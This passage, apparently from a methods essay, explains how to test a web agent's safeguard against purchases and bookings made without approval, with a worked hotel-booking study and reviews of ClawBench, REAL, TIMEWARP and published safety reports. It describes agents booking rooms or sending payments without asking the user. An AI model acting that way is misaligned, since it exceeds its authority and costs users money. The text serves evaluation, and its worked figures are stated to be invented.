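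Suppose the agent asks before booking on the German site but not on the American one. The cause might be the country, the A/B test bucket, or the agent's own randomness. Hannak and colleagues used twin profiles to measure noise in search results, and the same method can separate these three causes if the tester also repeats each comparison, say 100 times.

| Comparison | What can differ | Pairs with different decisions |
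|---|---|---|
| Two runs from copies of one German profile | The agent's own choices | 4% |
| Two German profiles with new cookies | Also the bucket | 10% |
| A German and an American profile, both with new cookies | Also the country | 25% |

Buckets add about 6 percentage points of disagreement, and the country adds about 15 more. The subtraction is rough because an experiment may run in only one of the countries. A tester who skipped the twins would have attributed all 25 points to the country.

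The first row matters even for tasks that never change. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers ran six agent set-ups ten times each on the same programming tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some of this variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the model picks its words least randomly.

One pair of twin profiles isn't enough, because both may land in the same bucket. If a site splits visitors 60/40 between two buckets, this happens 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and the tester sees no bucket effect. The profiles also need to visit at the same moment, which can slow a test down. When Jueckstock and colleagues synchronized their crawls, the home computer could handle only eight at a time, so every other location had to match its speed.

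The effect of logging in is harder to isolate than the effect of country, because logging in can also move the visitor to a different A/B test bucket. Testers can average out differences between buckets by comparing many accounts with many logged-out profiles, rather than one of each.

Even good controls can fail if a site varies too much. On Expedia and Hotels.com, the two clean searches that Hannak and colleagues sent alongside each volunteer's search rarely matched each other. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether those sites personalized results for the volunteers.

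### Recording and grouping the pages

The tester should save each page before the agent acts, since the click may change it. A useful record includes:

- the screenshot, page code, address and time
- the country, connection, device and login
- the total, the button's label and any preselected boxes
- the agent's proposed action and the safeguard's decision
- what the click did, or would have done
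- any refusal, and the page on which it happened

Someone then has to judge whether each decision was a miss. An AI model can do this cheaply, but its mistakes would distort the miss rate unless people checked a random share of its answers. Li and colleagues tested one way of combining a model's labels with labels from a trusted source, using records of real sessions with programming agents. To reach the same stopping point, the method needed 896 trusted labels instead of 3,045, but 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. That would be a good trade when sessions are easy to collect, but a poor one on a live travel site that limits visits.

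Next, the tester groups the pages into variants. Two pages belong to the same variant if no difference between them should affect the safeguard. For the hotel agent, the tester might group pages by the number of clicks before the booking, the wording of the last button, whether the total is visible, and any preselected extras, and ignore hotel names and photos.

Such a grouping is a guess about what the safeguard relies on, and it can be wrong. For example, a seemingly harmless dark theme stopped one of the agents in OpenApps from completing a task it could otherwise do. If the miss rate varies a lot within a group, the tester should look for a difference that the grouping left out. It's best to settle the grouping before looking at the misses, so that a tester can't keep redrawing the groups until the results look good.

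### Estimating what the sample hasn't shown

A random sample can also indicate how much is missing from it. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on code-breaking at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The tester counts the variants that appeared exactly once, $f_1$, and divides by the number of sessions:

$$\hat u = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

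If 12 of 200 randomly drawn sessions each show a variant that no other session in the sample shows, the tester can estimate that about 6% (12/200) of further sessions will show a variant they haven't seen.

This works because each of the 200 sessions can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 199. For 12 of them, the variant doesn't appear in any of the others. The next session is another random draw from the same site, so it should show a new variant at about the same rate, or about 6% of the time.

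The result depends heavily on what counts as a different variant. The same 200 sessions could give any of these answers:

| What counts as different | Variants seen once | Estimated share of sessions with an unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the screenshot | 200 | 100% |
| Button wording, clicks before booking, or preselected extras | 12 | 6% |
| Whether there is a review page | 0 | 0% |

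All three are correct uses of the formula, but only the second is much help to this tester. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect with text. Grouping by exact wording counts paraphrases as separate items, so more items are seen only once and the estimate rises. A report that gives the 6% should also state the grouping rule.

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent random draws. If the tester uses 20 profiles for ten sessions each, and each profile keeps its variant, every variant the tester sees appears at least ten times. The estimate is then zero, however many variants the 20 profiles missed. Counting one session per profile avoids this. Sessions from a deliberate search don't belong in the count, because earlier results influenced which pages the tester tried next.

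*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) examined how much such a bias matters in software testing. Böhme used the estimate with a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and concentrates on the promising ones. In tests on six programs, the estimate was reasonably accurate despite this bias and improved with more inputs. But fuzzers can run millions of inputs, while a website tester may have a few hundred sessions.

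With only 200 sessions, the 6% is a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound on the error, which at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points in either direction. The error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible mix of variants, but the tester still shouldn't treat 6% and 4% as different results.

A variant that appeared once is no longer unseen, but one run gives very little evidence about the safeguard's miss rate on that variant. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that appear too rarely for a reliable result. A tester might require at least 30 runs per variant and report the share of sessions whose variants have fewer.

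Many unseen variants may also be harmless. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, which is closer to what a developer needs. The developer decides what counts as new. For example, a developer who has already fixed a problem with preselected insurance could count a failure as new only if that fix wouldn't have prevented it. The estimate still doesn't account for how much harm a failure would do, so a one-in-a-million chance of booking the wrong $80 room counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of emptying a bank account.

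### A plan for a hotel-booking safeguard

The developer of the hotel agent can make up to 900 visits to one travel site. The developer uses 800 of them to estimate the miss rate and reserves the other 100 for a deliberate search, whose results are not counted in any of the percentages. Every test booking needs the user's approval, and the tester never gives it, so any booking that goes through is a miss.

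Because a miss creates a real reservation, the agent may choose only rooms that let the guest cancel free and pay at the hotel. Hannak and colleagues took similar care when they built up purchase histories, reserving at most one room at any hotel, at least a month ahead, and cancelling every reservation. Limiting the agent's choice of rooms protects the hotels but removes non-refundable rooms from the sampling frame, so the result can't cover the bookings that would cost users most.

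The developer divides the agent's bookings into four strata and starts with a pilot of 50 visits in each. *Position* (2025) describes this two-step approach, in which the first results determine how to allocate the rest of the budget. The site lets all 200 pilot visits through.

| Group | Share of bookings | Misses in 50 pilot visits | Neyman allocation of 800 visits | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
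| Laptop, saved card | 50% | 1 | 344 | 330 |
| Phone, saved card | 25% | 5 | 285 | 270 |
| Guest, no account | 20% | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Company account | 5% | 10 | 73 | 100 |

Guests had no misses in the pilot, so their estimated standard deviation would be zero and the rule would assign them no further visits. To avoid this, the developer adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary correct stop to every group before calculating. The final plan also gives each group at least 100 visits, because the developer wants a separate figure for each of the four. The totals include the pilot visits.

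The developer writes down the stopping rule before the first visit. If the safeguard misses 15 or more of the 50 pilot bookings in any group, the test stops so that the developer can fix the safeguard. Otherwise the test runs for all 800 visits, however good the early results look. If the developer changes the safeguard, the count restarts at zero.

The second part prevents the common mistake of checking the result after every visit and stopping as soon as it looks good enough, which often means stopping on a lucky streak. Developers who want to keep checking can instead use Li and colleagues' method, which calculates an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often they check it, but the method can need a lot of data. On the programming-agent records, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%, so 800 visits might well not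 be enough.

The full test gives these results:

| Group | Visits | Blocked | Misses | Miss rate | Variants seen once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, saved card | 330 | 30 | 6 of 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Phone, saved card | 270 | 20 | 25 of 250 | 10% | 10 |
| Guest, no account | 100 | 20 | 1 of 80 | 1.3% | 4 |
| Company account | 100 | 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 12 |

Together, the safeguard missed 48 of 710 bookings, or 6.8%. But the plan deliberately tested company accounts and phones more than their shares of bookings. Weighting each group by its real share gives

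$$0.50(0.02) + 0.25(0.10) + 0.20(0.0125) + 0.05(0.20) \approx 0.048$$

or about 4.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4% to 6.1%. The same weights applied to the variants seen once suggest that about 3.8% of bookings would meet a variant that the test hadn't seen in that group.

The interval assumes that all the visits are independent, which requires a different account or profile for each. If the developer had to reuse accounts, the design effect would widen the interval. Sakib and colleagues had a similar problem because their data included multiple pages from the same site. They repeatedly drew whole sites at random from their data and recalculated the result each time. The developer could do the same with whole accounts.

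The 90 blocked visits add a larger uncertainty if the site lets users' agents through. The overall miss rate would then be 4.2% if the safeguard had stopped correctly on all 90 visits and 15.6% if it had missed every one. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports results both with and without runs that made no genuine attempt at a task, because selecting runs by their outcome can bias a result. The developer should do the same with the blocked visits.

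Company accounts have the highest miss rate, but phones contribute more to the overall rate, accounting for 2.5 of the 4.8 percentage points compared with 1 point for company accounts. If the developer has time to fix only one before release, fixing the phone checkout would prevent more unapproved bookings, though the agent would still make one in five company-account bookings without asking the user first.

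## Where test variants can come from, and what a report should state

All the pages in the hotel-booking test came from a live site. A tester can also build a copy of a site, ask the site's owner for particular variants, or study records of the pages that deployed agents have encountered.

| Source | Variants it covers | What the tester controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live site | Those the site serves to the test profiles | Account, device, location and cookies | Variants for other users, and pages after a blocked payment |
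| Copy of a site | Those its builders made | Everything on the page | Differences the builders didn't think of |
| Site owner | Those on the owner's list | Which variant each test account gets | Pages that nobody planned, and other sites |
| Records from deployed agents | Those that users' agents reached | Almost nothing | Pages no agent reached, and often whether the user had approved the action |

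### Stopping a payment on a live site

If a safeguard fails during a test on a live site, the agent can spend real money. The hotel developer limited the possible loss by booking only rooms with free cancellation. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks the payment just before it reaches the site.

ClawBench gives agents 153 everyday tasks, such as purchases, bookings and job applications, on 144 live websites. A person first does each task, and an annotator notes the request that would commit the user, including its address and the data it must contain. When an agent attempts the task, software monitors the browser's outgoing requests. It saves the contents of any request that matches the annotator's description, blocks that request, and lets all others through. In the human runs, this method caught every request that would have committed the user and never blocked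 ordinary navigation.

The description comes from one person's run, so it could be incomplete on a site with many variants. Suppose the coffee-filter shop sends orders from its review page to one address and one-click orders to another. An annotator without a saved card would note only the first address. If an agent later got the one-click button and used it, the software could let a real purchase through.

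Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their safety claim to the requests they annotated. They also checked 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change something on a server. Only 464 contained words such as "checkout" or "payment", and none committed the user to anything irreversible. This is reassuring about their runs, but each run started with a clean browser profile, so the agents were unlikely to see the checkout a returning customer gets.

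The software can also react too early. On Soko Glam, a skincare shop, an agent was still typing the delivery address when the page sent a draft order with the address, city and phone number empty. The draft matched the description of the final request. A tester who counted every match as an unapproved purchase would have wrongly recorded a miss. Testers therefore need to read what the request contained.

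Blocking the final request also hides the pages that would follow it. Suppose the shop follows each order with an offer for a coffee grinder, which the customer can buy with one click using the same card. The agent never reaches that offer in the test because the shop never receives the first order. The tester also can't see whether the site would have asked for one more confirmation before charging the card. A test that blocks the final request can show whether the agent tried to pay without asking the user, but not what it would have done next.

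ClawBench's published scores don't measure a safeguard, because its instructions forbid agents to ask for confirmation. An agent that completes a checkout form and then stops to ask would fail the task. Of the 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the researchers examined closely, seven ended before the final submission. A safeguard test might count some of these seven as correct stops, but not the Soko Glam run, which ended while the agent was typing.

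A safeguard tester could keep the blocking software and change the instruction to "ask me before you pay". If the agent then sent the final request without approval, that would count as a miss. The test would still leave out some important actions, because Zhang and colleagues excluded paid subscriptions and any payment they couldn't safely intercept.

### Using the same procedure every time

Results from live sites are also hard to compare when testers follow different procedures. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) examined WebVoyager, an older set of 643 live tasks, and 11 published evaluations that used it. Eight of the 11 did not state where their tests were run, although location can change how hard a task is. For example, the sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's country.

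The revised version has 535 tasks and stricter rules. Each task names the website the agent must use. Dates are set relative to the day of the test, so "a hotel in 20 days' time" is equally far ahead for everyone. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA. The tester may repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not after the agent's mistake.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The rules can't account for the whole gap, because the tasks were also different.

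Most of these rules would also suit a safeguard test, but two need changes. Akkil and colleagues recommend using a US internet address for consistency. That makes agents easier to compare, but it removes the differences between countries that a safeguard tester may want to study. The tester could instead repeat the same procedure in each country.

If the site blocks one profile and the tester retries with a new one, the new profile may land in a different A/B test bucket. A tester who records only the successful attempt loses the evidence that the site blocked the first. The report should also state when a person solved a CAPTCHA, because the agent then reached a page it might not have reached alone.

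### Copies that repeat exactly

A copy of the site avoids most of these problems. For *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built working imitations of 11 well-known sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber. They fixed the prices, stock and dates, removed bot checks, and started every agent in a logged-in account.

An agent can place an unapproved order on such a copy without charging anyone. The tester can let the agent continue to the pages that ClawBench's method would hide. After the run, a program shows exactly what the agent changed by comparing the data the site has stored in the browser with the data from before the run.

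A fixed copy offers only one variant, but REAL has settings that change its pages. On its imitation of Uber, a tester can change the prices, delay a response, make a booking fail or load data for New York. The tester can then run the same task twice with only one difference between the runs. But none of those settings changes the number of steps before payment, the difference that mattered most in the coffee-filter example. Apps built to be reconfigured, like those in OpenApps and StressWeb, can cover more kinds of difference.

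For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The tasks and the underlying data stay the same across versions, but the pages and some of the steps change. In one version of the news site, for instance, the agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. The average shop page has about 4 clickable or fillable elements in one version and 35 in another.

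The versions imitate web design from different periods, so they aren't a sample of what a site shows different visitors today. But they show that testers can vary a copy of a site a great deal and still control the task. The main drawback is the work involved, which Ishmam and Marino estimate at about six times that of a normal test site, because each site needed six working versions.

### Whether to test on live sites or copies

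Testing on live sites can reveal differences that a developer might never think to build into a copy, such as a shop that hides its total on small phones. With a copy, a tester can repeat a run exactly and know what caused a change in the result. Garg and colleagues add that an outside tester can't make a live shop run out of stock or show an error on demand.

Ishmam and Marino make three objections to testing on live sites. The first is that important changes to a website take a long time, so a tester would have to repeat the experiment for months or years, and the right answers might change in the meantime. This is a good reason to use copies of sites to study change over time, but a much weaker one for variants that exist at the same time, because a tester can open two profiles together and compare them.

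They also object that live results are hard to reproduce and that AI judges may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues accept the first objection, and list A/B tests, region and account state among the causes. They keep a video, screenshots, network traffic and the agent's messages from every run, so that others can check the result even if the site never shows that page again. Their AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93% of one model's runs but only 85% of another's. A safeguard test may be easier to judge, since the main question is whether the agent asked before it tried to pay.

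The third objection is that bot detection interferes with live tests and will probably get stricter. This is harder to answer, because even with better records, a tester can't know what an agent would have done on a page it never reached.

The two methods work best one after the other. Suppose the hotel agent misses more bookings on phones in a live test, and the tester suspects that the hidden total is the cause. The tester builds two copies of the phone checkout that differ only in whether the total is visible, and runs the agent 100 times on each. If it misses 18 bookings with the total hidden and 2 with it visible, the hidden total is very probably a cause. The tester then returns to the live site to find out how many customers get the page with the hidden total.

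### Variants supplied by the site's owner

A site's owner can usually choose which variant a tester sees. Optimizely's documentation, for example, describes a list on which the owner can assign user IDs to specific variants, overriding the usual calculation. An outside tester can't edit that list, so they need the owner's cooperation.

The owner could get a similar result without a list, because the software calculates each customer's variant from an account number. For example, if the shop has released a feature to 1% of customers, the owner can run the calculation on a few hundred spare account numbers, without loading any pages, and give the tester an account that gets the feature.

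However, an account that the owner places in a variant may be unrealistic, because Optimizely's list also overrides the rules about who is eligible for an experiment. The shop could show the one-click button to a test account with no saved card, a combination that no real customer would get. An account chosen by its number is safer because it still has to meet the normal rules.

Owners can also tell the tester what share of visitors gets each variant, which is very hard to measure from outside. The tester would still have to adjust these figures for the agent's own users.

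An owner's list can be incomplete. It won't include accidents such as the faulty test that removed the search box from Microsoft's news site. Some owners may also have little reason to help, especially if they block agents or profit from a checkout that agents handle badly. A tester can check for gaps by visiting the site a few times with ordinary profiles and looking for pages that aren't on the list.

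### Records from deployed agents

Once a developer releases an agent, users will take it to pages that no tester tried, and the developer could find those pages in records of their sessions. OpenAI already runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in its public products. A large developer can therefore check every run if it commits enough computing power, although OpenAI's monitoring has a different purpose.

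To flag unfamiliar pages, the developer could describe each page by the features used to group variants in the test. For the hotel agent, a description might be "Reserve now, total hidden, insurance preselected". Software would compare each description with those from the test and count the pages that don't match any of them.

The count would also provide a check on the hotel test's estimate that about 3.8% of bookings would involve an unseen variant. If 12% of real bookings did, the test probably left out some kinds of customer, or the site had changed since the test.

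The description includes only what the developer thought to record, so matching would miss, for example, the administrator's "Remove" button, which looks the same as everyone else's.

Full records of checkout pages would also raise serious privacy problems, because they can contain names, home addresses and purchases that people want to keep private, such as medicines. The developer could create the short description on the user's own device and never collect the page itself. Even a short description might identify someone if only one customer gets that page. Requiring at least 20 people to get a page before the developer sees its description would reduce this risk, but it would also hide rare variants. With 1,000 users, the developer would never see a description of a page that reaches 1% of them, because only 10 people would get it.

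The records are also a biased sample. They come only from people who use the agent and agree to share data, and only from sites that allow the agent. People may stop using the agent after it buys something without asking, so the pages with the highest miss rates could gradually disappear from the records.

A miss can be hard to recognise in the records. If the agent buys a room without asking, the developer may not be able to tell whether the safeguard failed or the user had approved the purchase in advance. Complaints can help identify misses, but not every affected user will complain.

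Developers can build good tests from records of real use if they don't treat the results as estimates of how often failures normally occur. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use difficult examples from real conversations, many of them chosen because earlier models had responded poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A set of checkout pages where users had reported misses would need the same warning.

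### Whether alerts can replace advance testing

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues calculated that Bing had about 30 billion possible versions. No one can test that many, so they concluded that sites could no longer rely mainly on heavy testing before release to find faults, and should use alerts to identify problems as they happen.

This makes sense for a search engine because a bad search page usually does little harm to each person, and Bing can turn off the experiment that caused it. But an agent's unapproved payment may be impossible to undo, and the agent's developer can't turn off a shop's experiment. The shop's own alerts might not help either, because an unapproved purchase looks like an ordinary sale.

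Alerts can still protect later users. Suppose the hotel agent makes 1,000 bookings a day, a new variant appears in 5% of them, and the safeguard misses 40% of the bookings on that variant. It would then let through 20 unapproved bookings a day. If one in ten affected users complains the same day and five complaints trigger an alert, the alert would come after about two and a half days and 50 unapproved bookings. If the site's experiment runs for two weeks, an immediate fix would prevent another 230.

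The alert would not help the first 50 users. To protect them too, the developer could make the agent ask the customer before clicking anything on a page that doesn't match a tested variant. Suppose 3.8% of bookings involve such a page, with four harmless clicks on each. The agent would ask about 150 unnecessary questions per 1,000 bookings, all of them to the same 38 customers. That may be acceptable if it prevents unapproved bookings, but it wouldn't help when a page looks like a tested variant and a click has an effect that didn't occur in testing.

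The argument about billions of variants is also weaker for testing agent safeguards than for testing Bing, because most variants don't affect a safeguard's decision. Advance testing can cover the common variants that do, and alerts can help with the rarer ones.

### What developers publish about their test pages

To judge how far a safeguard score applies, readers need to know which pages produced it. OpenAI's 2025 document for ChatGPT agent, the source of the 100% score for financial transactions, also reports 100% for asking before changes to permissions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The section with these scores does not name any websites, account types, regions or page variants, or give the number of test cases.

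If OpenAI marked each run as a pass or a fail, the 99.9% implies at least 667 runs, because one failure in fewer runs would round to a lower figure. But those runs could have used 667 different pages or repeated a few pages many times, and the repeated runs would be much weaker evidence about other variants.

Scores for the same agent can differ between documents. In May 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of Operator asked for confirmation 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the previous version. The ChatGPT agent document, published in July, lists the same two versions at 92.1% and 90.8%. It gives no reason for the difference, so a reader can't tell whether the test cases, the scoring or something else changed.

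OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model took significantly fewer potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, than GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic browsing and professional settings. The overview gives no figures for the comparison and names no websites, but the full system card includes rates of unauthorized transactions in difficult workplace tests.

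Anthropic's summary of its safety tests for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious use, influence operations and resistance to hidden instructions, including in a browser. However, an agent that ignores a malicious page could still click a legitimate one-click button without asking.

Public leaderboards can leave out the same details. The one for *Online Mind2Web* lists each agent's model, accuracy, cost and number of runs, but not the region, account state or page variants it was tested with. Every entry comes from a single run. The top two scores, 42.33% and 40.00%, differ by seven tasks out of 300, so chance or an easier set of variants could easily explain the gap.

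### A filled-in report entry

The hotel-booking test could produce the following entry. All the details are invented, and the main results are those of the 800-visit test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Version 2.3 of the agent and its safeguard, in the released browser extension, which doesn't declare itself to sites |
| Site and dates | One travel site, 9–20 November 2026 |
| Actions tested | Bookings that need the user's approval, limited to rooms with free cancellation and payment at the hotel |
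| Profiles | 800, each used once: 330 laptops and 270 phones with saved cards, 100 guests and 100 company accounts |
| Vantage points | Home connections in 12 US cities |
| What counts as a different variant | Clicks before booking, wording of the last button, whether the total is visible, or preselected extras; chosen before the test |
| Blocked visits | 90 of 800 (11%), not counted as misses or correct stops |
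| Overall miss rate | 4.8%, weighted by each group's share of bookings (95% interval 3.4% to 6.1%) |
| Possible effect of blocked visits | Overall miss rate of 4.2% if the safeguard would have stopped correctly on all of them, or 15.6% if it would have missed them all |
| False stop rate | 31 of 2,840 harmless clicks (1.1%), unweighted |
| Unseen variants | About 3.8% of bookings |
| Deliberate search | 100 further visits, left out of every rate; the safeguard missed each booking made with a button labelled "Hold my room" |
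| Saved evidence | Screenshots, page code, proposed actions and safeguard decisions for every visit |
| Limits of the claim | Doesn't cover non-refundable rooms, visitors outside the US, other sites or later versions of the agent |

The entry should also give the results for each group:

| Group | Share of bookings | Visits not blocked | Variants seen | Seen only once | Miss rate (approximate 95% interval) |
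|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, saved card | 50% | 300 | 21 | 6 | 2% (1% to 4%) |
| Phone, saved card | 25% | 250 | 27 | 10 | 10% (7% to 14%) |
| Guest, no account | 20% | 80 | 11 | 4 | 1.3% (0.2% to 7%) |
| Company account | 5% | 80 | 19 | 12 | 20% (13% to 30%) |

Readers can use these figures to work out a rate for their own situation. A business whose staff book only through company accounts should expect the agent to miss about 20% of the bookings that need approval, not 4.8%. If half of a customer's bookings are on a phone with a saved card and half are through a company account, the expected rate is 15%. A customer in Germany can't calculate a rate from this entry, because every visit came from the US.
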